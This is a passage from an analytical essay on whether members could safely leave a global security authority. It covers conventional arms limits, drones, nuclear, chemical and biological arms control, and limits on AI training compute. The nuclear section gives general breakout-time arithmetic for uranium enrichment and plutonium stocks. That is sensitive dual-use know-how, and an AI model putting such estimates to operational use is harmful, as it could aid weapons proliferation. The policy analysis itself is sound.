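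### The treaty that limited tanks in Europe

The idea of making large attacks harder reached East-West negotiations in the late 1980s. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced deep cuts in Soviet forces and the withdrawal of assault-landing and river-crossing units from the front. Without river-crossing units, an army can still defend a river but has trouble advancing across it.

On 19 November 1990, the 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It covered land from the Atlantic to the Urals and limited the five kinds of weapon an army would need for a surprise attack or a large offensive. Both blocs had the same ceilings, and no single country could hold more than about a third of the two blocs' combined total.

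| Weapon | Ceiling for each bloc | Most that one country could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

Lower limits for particular zones kept either side from massing weapons in the centre of Europe or on its flanks. Governments exchanged detailed lists of their weapons and units every year, and inspectors could visit declared sites at short notice. By the end of 1995, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. But the limits did not apply east of the Urals, where the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons before signing.

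Conetta and Knight, who advocated defensive armies, argued that equal numbers would not guarantee stability, because a front does not shrink when armies do. If a division can hold 25 kilometres, the defender needs 32 divisions to hold an 800-kilometre front. If both sides cut their forces to 20 divisions, the defender can hold only 500 kilometres, leaving 300 kilometres open to attack. This was one reason they wanted a web of reservists to cover the ground. The treaty cut the number of weapons but left each government free to organise the rest for attack.

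The Warsaw Pact, one of the treaty's two blocs, dissolved in 1991, and several of its former members later joined NATO. In 1999, the parties signed an adapted version with national ceilings in place of the bloc ceilings, but NATO governments would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova as it had promised. Russia suspended the original treaty on 12 December 2007, complaining of NATO's enlargement and its failure to ratify the new version, and stopped supplying data and accepting inspections. In 2011, the United States and its allies stopped meeting their obligations towards Russia. Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, and NATO's members suspended the treaty in response.

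For about 15 years, the treaty made it much harder to prepare a surprise attack across Europe. But its ceilings were designed for a war between two blocs, and they were too high to protect a single small country. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with far fewer tanks than its old ceiling would have allowed. Under a global authority, ceilings low enough to protect the weakest member could leave members too weak to deter the authority.

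Møller considers whether other regions could copy the rule that no country may hold more than a third of the weapons. He doubts that India, which is larger than all its neighbours combined, would accept it. If the rule applied to a global authority, it would mainly protect members that left together, because an authority with a third of the world's tanks could still overwhelm a member that left alone with 2 per cent of them.

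### How Japan acquired long-range missiles

Japan's constitution of 1947 renounces war, and its governments have long described their military policy as exclusively defence-oriented. Japan may use force only after an attack, and only the minimum needed for self-defence. For decades it avoided long-range bombers, intercontinental missiles and attack aircraft carriers. In the early 1970s, it removed the refuelling equipment from its new Phantom fighters because neighbours might see the planes as bombers.

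The policy always left room for longer-range weapons. In 1956, Prime Minister Ichiro Hatoyama's government said that Japan could lawfully strike a missile base abroad if it had no other way to stop an attack. Japan later bought tanker aircraft, and in 2018 it decided to adapt two helicopter carriers for F-35B fighters. In December 2022, it decided to acquire a "counterstrike capability", arguing that missile defences alone were no longer enough against the missiles its neighbours were building. It ordered up to 400 American Tomahawk cruise missiles and began extending the range of its own Type 12 anti-ship missile from about 200 kilometres to about 1,000.

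The defence ministry scheduled the first longer-range Type 12 missiles for deployment in Kumamoto, in south-western Japan, by March 2026, a year earlier than first planned. The budget the cabinet approved in December 2025 included about 970 billion yen for long-range missiles and about 100 billion for a drone system for coastal defence. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government planned to revise the 2022 strategy by the end of 2026. Japan still calls its policy exclusively defence-oriented and rules out pre-emptive strikes.

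Japan has not become an invader by Boserup's test, because it has only a small force able to land on a hostile shore. But its missiles could destroy airfields and ports in a neighbouring country. Each time Japan added a new kind of weapon, it could point to a real threat and to a legal opinion that allowed the weapon. A member that feared bombing by the authority could make the same case for missiles able to reach the authority's bases, and those missiles could also reach other members. Japan's example suggests that a promise to use forces only for defence does too little to limit what those forces can become.

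### Leaving a treaty to get mines back

Some governments have had the opposite problem, because a treaty denied them a weapon suited to holding ground. Møller notes that mines fit well into non-offensive defence because they stay where soldiers put them. But they also remain after the war, and he cites an estimate of 25,000 civilian casualties a year in the mid-1990s. When he wrote, campaigners were seeking a ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. He thought that if the campaign succeeded, designers of defensive armies should find substitutes, even expensive ones.

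In 1997 the campaigners won a convention, signed in Ottawa, that bans the use, production and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines. Russia never joined. Finland, which has a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland and four other states on NATO's eastern side decided they needed the mines again.

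| State | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The convention requires six months' notice of withdrawal. If the departing state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal takes effect only when the conflict ends. All five states left while at peace. Ukraine, also a party, was already at war and could not lawfully leave in time to use the mines. In July 2025, it announced that it was suspending the convention instead. Several other parties objected that the convention does not allow suspension.

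Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the convention, so the military case for leaving was not overwhelming. Anti-tank mines remained legal for everyone, and some armies can protect a minefield with artillery or drones instead of anti-personnel mines. But the five states judged an extra obstacle to be worth endangering civilians and weakening the ban.

A similar rule in a global authority's treaty would endanger members. If a member gave notice of leaving a limit on defensive weapons, the authority could start a small war before the six-month notice period ended and claim that the limit still applied. This is another reason for members to keep such weapons from the beginning, or at least to have a right to regain them that an attack could not suspend. That right should not cover catastrophic weapons, since a state at war has the strongest motive to build them.

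### Drones over Ukraine

The fibre-optic drones that Grin and Unterseher wanted in 1988 are now common. Russian and Ukrainian troops began using large numbers of small explosive drones controlled through fibre-optic cables in 2024, because the enemy cannot jam a signal sent through a cable. Cheaper radio-controlled drones were already widespread. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment being damaged or destroyed.

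Drones have made it hard to gather troops for an attack. Operators can spot and hit a column of vehicles many kilometres behind the front, so both armies in Ukraine now move soldiers forward in groups of two or three, often on foot or by motorcycle. Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington calculated in January 2026 that Russia's main offensives since 2024 had advanced by an average of only 15 to 70 metres a day. Ukraine had fewer soldiers and often fewer shells, so this slow pace is encouraging for a member defending itself against a larger authority.

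Mines, artillery and poor Russian tactics also slowed the advance, so drones were only part of the reason. Drones can help an attacker too. In early 2025, Russian drone crews attacked the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region, which helped force the Ukrainians out. Those troops had entered Kursk in August 2024 with armoured vehicles, electronic jammers and drones of their own, and had taken about 1,000 square kilometres within weeks. An army that had spent two years mainly defending its own country could still cross a border where the other side was unprepared.

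The industry that makes short-range drones can also make strategic weapons. Fire Point, a Ukrainian company, sells the FP-1, a propeller-driven drone with a reported range of about 1,600 kilometres. Its FP-2 has a similar airframe but carries a heavier warhead about 200 kilometres. An inspector who found a factory building FP-2s could not rule out that it would build FP-1s the next month. Even a short-range drone can strike far away if someone carries it close to its target. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and damaged or destroyed a number of bombers.

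This weakens an old argument for defensive armies. Flanagan feared that the Soviet Union might adopt a defensive posture and later abandon it. Science for Peace replied that NATO could adjust its defences faster than the Soviet Union could rebuild an offensive force. That was plausible when an offensive force needed thousands of tanks, but a drone factory can change its products in months. Long-range drones alone still cannot occupy a country, so it would remain useful to limit armoured vehicles, landing ships and transport aircraft, which are larger, slower to build and easier to count than drones.

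### A force that can resist but not conquer

Slovenia came close to having a force built only for defence in 1991. When it declared independence in June, its territorial defence had kept only a minority of its weapons out of the Yugoslav army's hands. Its soldiers and police surrounded barracks, blocked roads and shot down helicopters. The fighting lasted ten days and killed fewer than a hundred people, and the Yugoslav army then agreed to leave. Slovenia could not have conquered any of its neighbours with that force. But Serbia's leaders had little wish to keep Slovenia, which had few Serbs. They fought for years in Croatia, which had many more.

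A medium-sized member could now build a much stronger defence. It could prepare positions deep inside its territory and train large reserves, supplied with mines, air defences and short-range drones. It could keep only enough armour for local counter-attacks, store its supplies in fixed depots, and do without landing ships and long-range transport. An authority that invaded would probably suffer very heavy losses, and neighbours of similar size would have little to fear from the member's army.

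An authority that bombed the member instead, or seized a small, valuable area and dug in, would be harder to resist. Quick local counter-attacks might recover the area before the authority's troops had fortified it. If the counter-attacks or the member's air defences failed, the member would want long-range missiles, as Japan did, or a larger armoured force, as Croatia did. Neighbours could tolerate a few of either, but a few might not be enough to change the authority's mind. Limiting the authority's forces could not remove the problem entirely, because the authority would have to keep some bombers or missiles to destroy a bomb factory.

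Very large members pose a separate difficulty. Russia needs armoured forces and transport aircraft just to defend its own distant borders, and Møller thinks the Baltic states could not withstand a determined Russian attack even if both they and Russia reorganised their armies for defence. The Baltic states would need allies, or a guarantee from the authority itself. A small country in that position might want the authority to be strong enough to suppress its large neighbour, even if the neighbour only wanted to leave.

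## Can nuclear, chemical and biological weapons be separated from civilian industry?

A member can defend its territory with mines, drones and trained reservists, without nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An authority could therefore ban those weapons and leave its members' armies alone. Civilian industry is a harder problem, because fuel plants, chemical works and vaccine laboratories use much of the knowledge and equipment needed to make the weapons. If the authority takes over these industries, its members will depend on it, but if all the industries stay in national hands, a member may be only weeks from a nuclear bomb when it withdraws.

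### The 1946 list of dangerous activities

The closest precedent is the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, an American plan for atomic energy set out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It was the work of five consultants appointed in January 1946 by a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. Their leader was David Lilienthal, who chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power corporation, and they included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory.

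The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. If states could mine uranium and run reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each mine and reactor was really for, and rival governments would have good reason to deceive them. The consultants proposed an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, as the only body allowed to carry out dangerous activities. Under this plan, Barnard and colleagues wrote, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal", so anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they meant to do with the uranium.

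The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: finding the raw material, turning it into bomb material and building the weapon. An international agency would therefore control uranium mining and research on atomic explosives. It would also run every plant for making plutonium or enriching uranium (raising the share of uranium-235, the form that splits most easily). States and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, under light supervision, operate power stations.

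The power stations were safe only if bomb material could be denatured, that is, mixed with something that made it useless for weapons but left it usable as fuel. The consultants thought a country that diverted the fuel from one such power station might need two or three years to make a few bombs. But only the agency could produce the fuel, which it would lease to the operators. The agency would also have to generate about one kilowatt in its own dangerous reactors for every kilowatt from a safe one. A member that left would lose its fuel supplier and perhaps the half of its atomic power that the agency generated.

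In a press notice of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the Department of State acknowledged that public discussion had raised questions about denaturing, and General Leslie Groves called in leading scientists to assess how much safety it gave.

The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as science advanced, so they wanted the agency to do its own research on explosives and be the first to know when a safe activity had become dangerous. They also warned against giving it more than security required, since too much centralisation might "make the price of security seem too high". An agency that both decides which activities are dangerous and takes them over needs some outside check. The United Nations negotiators who took up the plan saw this need. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the United States Congress, describes their proposal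 that the agency hold its materials in trust for the member states, within limits fixed by treaty.

### Spreading the plants among countries

Barnard and colleagues did not expect the agency to be able to defend its plants against the countries around them, and thought a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They relied instead on a charter that would spread plants and stockpiles across countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs.

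Suppose the agency has ten equal plants, two in each of five countries. If one government seizes its two plants to build bombs, the other four countries can use the remaining eight, and will probably build bombs faster if they act together and at once. The plan therefore banned national bombs but relied, as a last resort, on other countries' ability to build them.

This protects the five hosts better than it protects other countries. A country without a plant would have to hope that a host would rearm on its behalf. And a host could hardly leave the agency peacefully. Either the agency would keep making bomb material inside a country that had left, or it would have to dismantle the plants before the exit, or the host would take them over, which everyone else would see as a seizure. A global authority that wanted to make exit safe would do better to keep such plants out of countries that might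 leave. But then the few countries that had them would gain a dangerous advantage over the rest.

The United States would have had that advantage at the start. In its chapter on the transition, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (reproduced by Atomic Archive) reassured Americans that some plants would remain in the United States throughout, so the country would be in a favourable position to make atomic weapons if the plan broke down halfway.

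### Baruch, the veto and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch first revised it to make it more acceptable to business. Wu recounts that mining executives objected to international ownership of uranium, so Baruch proposed giving the agency "dominion" over it, with the exact controls varying from mine to mine.

Baruch also added punishments, which went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). His speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the agency's plants and wilfully interfering with the agency's work. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. He argued that the Council could not spend time debating,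 because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Delegates applauded the speech, but in private many called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*.

The offences Baruch proposed would have made exit very difficult. A member that sent the inspectors home would have been guilty of interfering with the agency's work, and one that took over the plant on its own soil would have been guilty of seizure. Baruch defended the plan in October by arguing that states give up some sovereignty in every treaty they freely sign. In a footnote, Wu remarks that Baruch might have added that the right to withdraw is also part of sovereignty.

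The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June that governments should instead ban atomic weapons first, destroy all existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards. He rejected any weakening of the veto. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", because it would let the agency interfere in a country's internal life and eventually act arbitrarily. His own government was one of the most arbitrary in the world, but his objection was fair, because an agency that owns a country's source of power can put pressure on it without using force.

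Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would accept periodic inspections of declared sites but no permanent inspectors, and its proposals barely covered secret sites. The United States would not give up its bombs until controls were working.

Better terms would probably not have saved the plan. The documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely, but Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Decades later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. On 31 December 1946, the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further. The Soviet Union tested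 its first bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly suspended the talks that November.

### Reactor fuel and breakout time

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, went back to the method Lilienthal's consultants had rejected. States own their nuclear plants and promise to use them peacefully, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that no material has gone missing. The treaty even calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right".

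| Activity | Acheson-Lilienthal plan, 1946 | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | Agency only | Allowed, with little inspection |
| Enriching uranium | Agency only | Allowed under inspection |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Agency only | Allowed under inspection |
| Power stations | Allowed with leased, denatured fuel | Allowed under inspection |
| Making nuclear explosives | Agency only, for research | Forbidden, except to five nuclear-armed states |

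The main weakness of this arrangement is enrichment. In 1946, a committee of scientists advising the United Nations pointed out that most of the stages needed for peaceful purposes are also needed for weapons. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To make reactor fuel that is 4 per cent uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms. To reach the 90 per cent typical of weapons, it has to remove only about 167 more.

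Counting atoms is a crude measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium. Analysts of Iran's programme usually estimate that about 70 per cent of the work of reaching weapons grade is done by the time uranium is enriched to 3.5 per cent, the level used in reactor fuel, and about 90 per cent once it reaches 20 per cent. A plant that would need ten months to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium would need about three months if it started with a large enough stock of reactor fuel, and about one month if that stock were enriched to 20 per cent. The country would still have to build the weapon, but it could do that in a small workshop that inspectors might never find.

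The scale of civilian enrichment makes the problem worse. An enrichment plant big enough to fuel one large power station could instead make material for more than 20 bombs a year. A member that makes all its own nuclear fuel therefore has a short breakout time, even if it has never considered building a bomb.

Lilienthal's consultants described the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee as huge and said they used enormous amounts of power. They thought this would probably always be true of enrichment plants, but added that it was "not a law of nature". Modern centrifuge plants are far smaller and use a small fraction of the electricity, so they are much easier to hide.

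Plutonium raises the same difficulty. Japan has no nuclear weapons and accepts full inspection, but in recent years it has kept more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium in the country, which it plans to use as reactor fuel. Inspectors assume for accounting purposes that eight kilograms could make a bomb. By that measure, the stock is enough for about 1,000 bombs. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, described such cases in the title of a 1976 essay, "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules", reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009).

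A country can have nuclear power without plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates agreed to do neither. Its four reactors now produce about a quarter of its electricity from imported fuel. A member of a global authority could do the same and store several years' fuel in a warehouse, since a large reactor uses only about 25 tonnes a year. That stock would keep its reactors running if it left the authority, but it could not quickly make a bomb from the fuel without an enrichment plant.

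### Weapons defined by their purpose

The chemical and biological conventions could not forbid operations regardless of motive, as the consultants' approach did, because some of the same materials have civilian uses. Chlorine was a weapon in the First World War, but cities need it to make drinking water safe. Laboratories have to grow dangerous germs to test vaccines. The conventions therefore rely on the general-purpose criterion, which forbids a substance unless it is meant for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A laboratory may lawfully keep a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not a warehouse full of it.

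Unlike a list, the criterion covers weapons that nobody has invented yet. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also has lists, which its inspectors use to decide where to look. In 2018, when Russian operatives used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, neither it nor chlorine was on those lists, but using either as a weapon was still illegal.

Inspection is weak because measuring how much of a substance a state holds doesn't show what the state intends to do with it. This is often manageable for chemical weapons, because an army needs tonnes of poison gas and has to store it and fill shells with it. Biological weapons are harder to control because germs multiply, so a state with the right factory can keep only a small sample and grow a large stock when it wants one.

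The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto, as Baruch had feared. Negotiators spent years on a protocol for visits and declarations, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that the visits would not catch cheats and would put commercial secrets and its own biodefence work at risk.

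The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that look after the treaty, but it broke the convention with a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that used real medical work as cover for weapons research. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992, President Yeltsin admitted that the army had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

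Several of the Soviet factories were on standby to produce germs if war threatened. An inspector who visited one in peacetime might have found large fermenters but no weapons, and been told a plausible story about vaccines or pesticides.

American projects show that the criterion can also fail when a government may be telling the truth. In September 2001, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs. A Pentagon agency had built a small production plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed, and another planned to reproduce a modified germ that Russian scientists had described. Officials said that the projects were defensive, and the convention allows work for protective purposes. Critics replied that its ban on devices for delivering germs has no exception for defence, and that Washington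 would have protested loudly if Iran had done the same.

Both sides were partly right, because a country can't prepare for a weapon it doesn't understand, and its neighbours can't tell how far the preparations go. A member of a global authority would face the same problem, and so would the authority, whose laboratory staff would know more about germ weapons than anyone else. It would help if outside scientists could visit the authority's laboratories too.

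### Is the ability to rearm a comfort or a danger?

Even if a country gives up its weapons and its most dangerous plants, its engineers will remember how to build them. Writers on disarmament disagree about whether this latent capability makes the world safer.

In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell proposes deterring cheats by the threat of rearmament, which depends on states keeping the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons. By Pavković's account, states would also keep defences against them, and inspectors would monitor each state's ability to rebuild within an agreed short time. Nobody would use force to stop a cheat, because rearmament by the others would restore something like the old balance of terror. Deudney made the ability to rearm one of three parts of his own plan for mutual restraints. Both men treat it as insurance that people hope never to use.

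Schelling argued in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962) that disarmament can't abolish deterrence, because any state can threaten to rearm. Whether states have reason to race depends on how much they gain from a head start. If the first country to finish a few bombs can stop the others from finishing theirs, every country has a reason to start early. If all can finish at about the same time, and none can destroy the others' plants, nobody gains much by starting. Slowing rearmament doesn't necessarily remove the reason to start early, since states may still want to finish first.

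Schelling was gloomier 47 years later. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he compares "having" the bomb with Switzerland's army, which hardly exists on an ordinary day but could exist the next day. He thinks we should ask how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two, but India might now need only a few weeks to rebuild. A government could also cheat a little, because enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his refrigerator's freezer. He expects a "responsible" government to hide some and to assume others have done the same.

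In Schelling's account, ten to sixteen countries would keep plans for rapid rearmament, with targets already chosen on each other's territory. If a war seemed likely and they raced to rearm, the winner might bomb its rivals' laboratories, demand that they admit its inspectors, or try to kill their leaders, and could sincerely call any of these self-defence. He offers one hopeful idea, a "rearmament agreement", under which both sides would quickly build small deterrent forces and use the disarmament inspectors to check them.

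In a reply published as a guest post on the Arms Control Center's website, *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) agrees that every responsible government would have a plan to rearm, but thinks it would weigh the drawbacks before carrying it out. He draws on the writer Ward Wilson, who argues that destroying cities does not win wars. In the American Civil War, the Confederacy lost Atlanta and its capital, Richmond, but the fighting ended only when its armies faced certain defeat. Bollfrass also thinks that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to matter, and that they would have disarmed only if relations between them had greatly improved.

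The argument about relations is his best one for a treaty between friendly powers. It is much less reassuring about exit, because a member that fears being forced back is no longer on good terms with the authority. One bomb can't defeat an army, but that may not matter to a government that expects to lose its independence, since it only needs the authority to fear losing a city.

### Latent capability as a way out

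That fear could make latent capability a member's strongest exit capacity. In the earlier model, the authority weighed an expected gain of 50 from suppressing an exit (half of 100) against a loss of 60, and let the member go. Suppose the member can also try to build a bomb during the war, and the authority puts the loss from a finished bomb at 500. If the member has a 20 per cent chance of finishing, the expected loss from suppression rises by 100, to 160. The member could not afford enough mines and drones to add as much.

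But the same capability gives the authority a stronger reason to attack. If it thinks a member allowed to leave is 30 per cent likely to build a bomb, preventing that is worth another 150, and its expected gain from suppression rises to 125 (half of 250).

| The member's position | Expected gain from suppression | Expected cost | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No latent capability | 50 | 60 | Lets the member go |
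| Latent capability that survives the first attack (20 per cent chance of a bomb) | 125 | 160 | Lets the member go |
| Latent capability that the authority can mostly destroy (2 per cent chance) | 125 | 70 | Suppresses |

With these invented figures, a member whose plants are easy to destroy is worse off than one with no plants, because the authority has to attack early. To deter an attack, the member has to keep its chance of finishing a bomb above 13 per cent, which it could do by burying its plants or hiding some of its material. The authority's inspectors exist to prevent both of these steps.

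Schell's proposal to inspect countries' ability to rebuild nuclear weapons is difficult to apply here for the same reason. He assumes there is no central force, so it does little harm if countries know where each other's plants are. A global authority could use the inspectors' records to target those plants. If it could destroy a member's plants before they produced weapons, they wouldn't help that member leave, and if it couldn't, it couldn't enforce the ban on nuclear weapons. An authority could more easily tolerate a member with a strong army than one with a well-protected ability to build a bomb.

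If the authority has the world's only nuclear weapons, members' ability to build their own may be their only answer to a nuclear threat, and it would be rash to give it up. They need that ability much less under a ban that also covers the authority. The ability is also very unequal. Japan or Germany could probably build a bomb quickly, while most countries could not build one in a decade, so an authority that tolerated this ability would be protecting the ability of rich industrial members to leave.

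A slower kind of latent capability may be tolerable. A member with power stations, stored fuel and trained engineers, but no enrichment or plutonium plants, might be several years from a bomb. The bomb would come too late to win a war over the member's exit, so the authority would have less reason to strike in the first weeks, when the member would have to rely on territorial defence. The prospect of a bomb might still worry a tyranny that hoped to last for generations. Schelling's warning about long races applies here, but several years would at least give both sides time to look for a settlement.

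A modern vaccine industry could produce a biological weapon within months or less. No member could safely give that industry up, least of all one that might have to face an epidemic alone, so the authority would have to let departing members keep it. It could ask them to keep admitting inspectors to a few high-risk laboratories after they left, but it could never be sure what the rest of the industry was doing.

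## Can dangerous AI be separated from the AI a member needs?

A vaccine plant has to be converted before it can produce a weapon, but an AI model that looks for flaws in a bank's software can look for flaws in another country's power grid as soon as somebody changes its instructions. Most drafters of AI agreements have therefore tried to control how people make powerful models, not the models that already exist.

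### Limits on training

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Engineers measure the scale of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and training GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵.

Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Anyone could do a smaller run without approval. Models that existed before the agreement could stay in use, because many of them have published weights that nobody can withdraw, but nobody could retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

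To enforce these limits, governments would have to declare every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and open it to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be too slow to get round the ban in practice.

The draft would also restrict research on better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. It would not restrict specialised work such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The coalition's technical body could allow training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for uses such as self-driving cars. The draft's examples do not include defence. The head of the technical body could exempt anything he or she considered safe, but either the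 United States or China could veto the exemption.

### Limits on what a model can do

A limit on computation limits danger only crudely. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that a capability limit might cover systems that can copy themselves without help, do a large share of today's intellectual work, or carry out cyber attacks at a certain level. He thinks such limits are possible, but nobody has yet specified one that a determined cheat could not get round, and governments would disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict. He therefore favours a computation limit that governments can relax later.

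If the agreement limited capabilities by banning models that are good at cyber attack, a member that might leave would also lose the models it needs to find weaknesses in its own networks.

Some proposals combine the two kinds of limit. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, published by the Oxford research group Forethought, proposes giving an international project a monopoly only on training that is both above a high threshold and aimed at certain dangerous abilities. The main one is automating AI research, because AI that improves itself could quickly become far more powerful. The article compares this rule to the law against fraud, which governments enforce without a precise list of every fraud. It acknowledges a weakness in the rule, since somebody might add a forbidden ability to a permitted model with a little further training.

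| Proposal | What the agreement forbids or reserves | What a member could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | New training above 10²⁴; retraining old models above 10²³; research towards superintelligence | Run existing models; train small ones freely and medium ones with approval |
| Forethought's plan for a joint project | Training above 10²⁷ without the project's approval | Train anything smaller |
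| Forethought's combined limit | Very large runs aimed at automating AI research or at catastrophic weapons | Train large models for other purposes, perhaps with permission |
| Capability limits, as Finke describes them | Models with listed abilities, whatever their size | Train at any scale if the model lacks those abilities |

The thresholds in the first two rows differ by a factor of 1,000. A member held to the lower one would probably train models worse than those it already had, while the higher one would let it train a model with nearly 50 times the computation of GPT-4. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) defines the frontier as any training run larger than those yet carried out, which he put at 10²⁶. A limit defined that way rises whenever somebody sets a record, so it would let members train larger models every year but do little to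 stop the danger from growing.

### How a computation limit decays

Finke points out that a limit on computation would slow AI without stopping it, because better data and methods let engineers get more from the same number of operations. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will fall a hundredfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations, in log 100 / log *g* years.

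| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until a 10²⁴ model needs only 10²² | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 7.8 | Slow end of the range in Ho and colleagues |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | Rate that Scher and colleagues use |
| 4-fold | 3.3 | Dario Amodei's guess in January 2025 |
| 5.3-fold | 2.8 | Fast end of the range in Ho and colleagues |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | A rate slightly above that range |

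*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which leaves out many later gains from training models to reason and use tools. Progress may therefore be faster for the abilities that worry governments most. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed that the computation needed falls about fourfold a year.

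At the threefold rate, an ability that would take 16 unmonitored chips two years today would take them about two months in 2.3 years, and a week in 4.2 years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

The ban on research is meant to stop this decay. It might work fairly well for a while, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. But a small group with ordinary computers might still find a better method, and such work is very hard to detect.

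If methods kept improving threefold a year despite the ban, the authority would have to tighten its limits to keep the danger constant. The limit of 16 unmonitored chips would need to fall to one after two and a half years. After five years, the ceiling on training would need to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹, well below the level at which anyone may train freely today. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it.

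A member could therefore join under one definition of civilian AI and later be held to a much narrower one, approved by the two governments it might most need to resist. The change might be entirely justified, but it would still make it harder for the member to leave.

### The AI that defence needs

A member organised for territorial defence can do a lot with small models. The image-recognition software that lets a drone follow a vehicle usually takes far less than 10²² operations to train, as does much of the software that sorts radar signals for air defence. Training limits would not affect this software.

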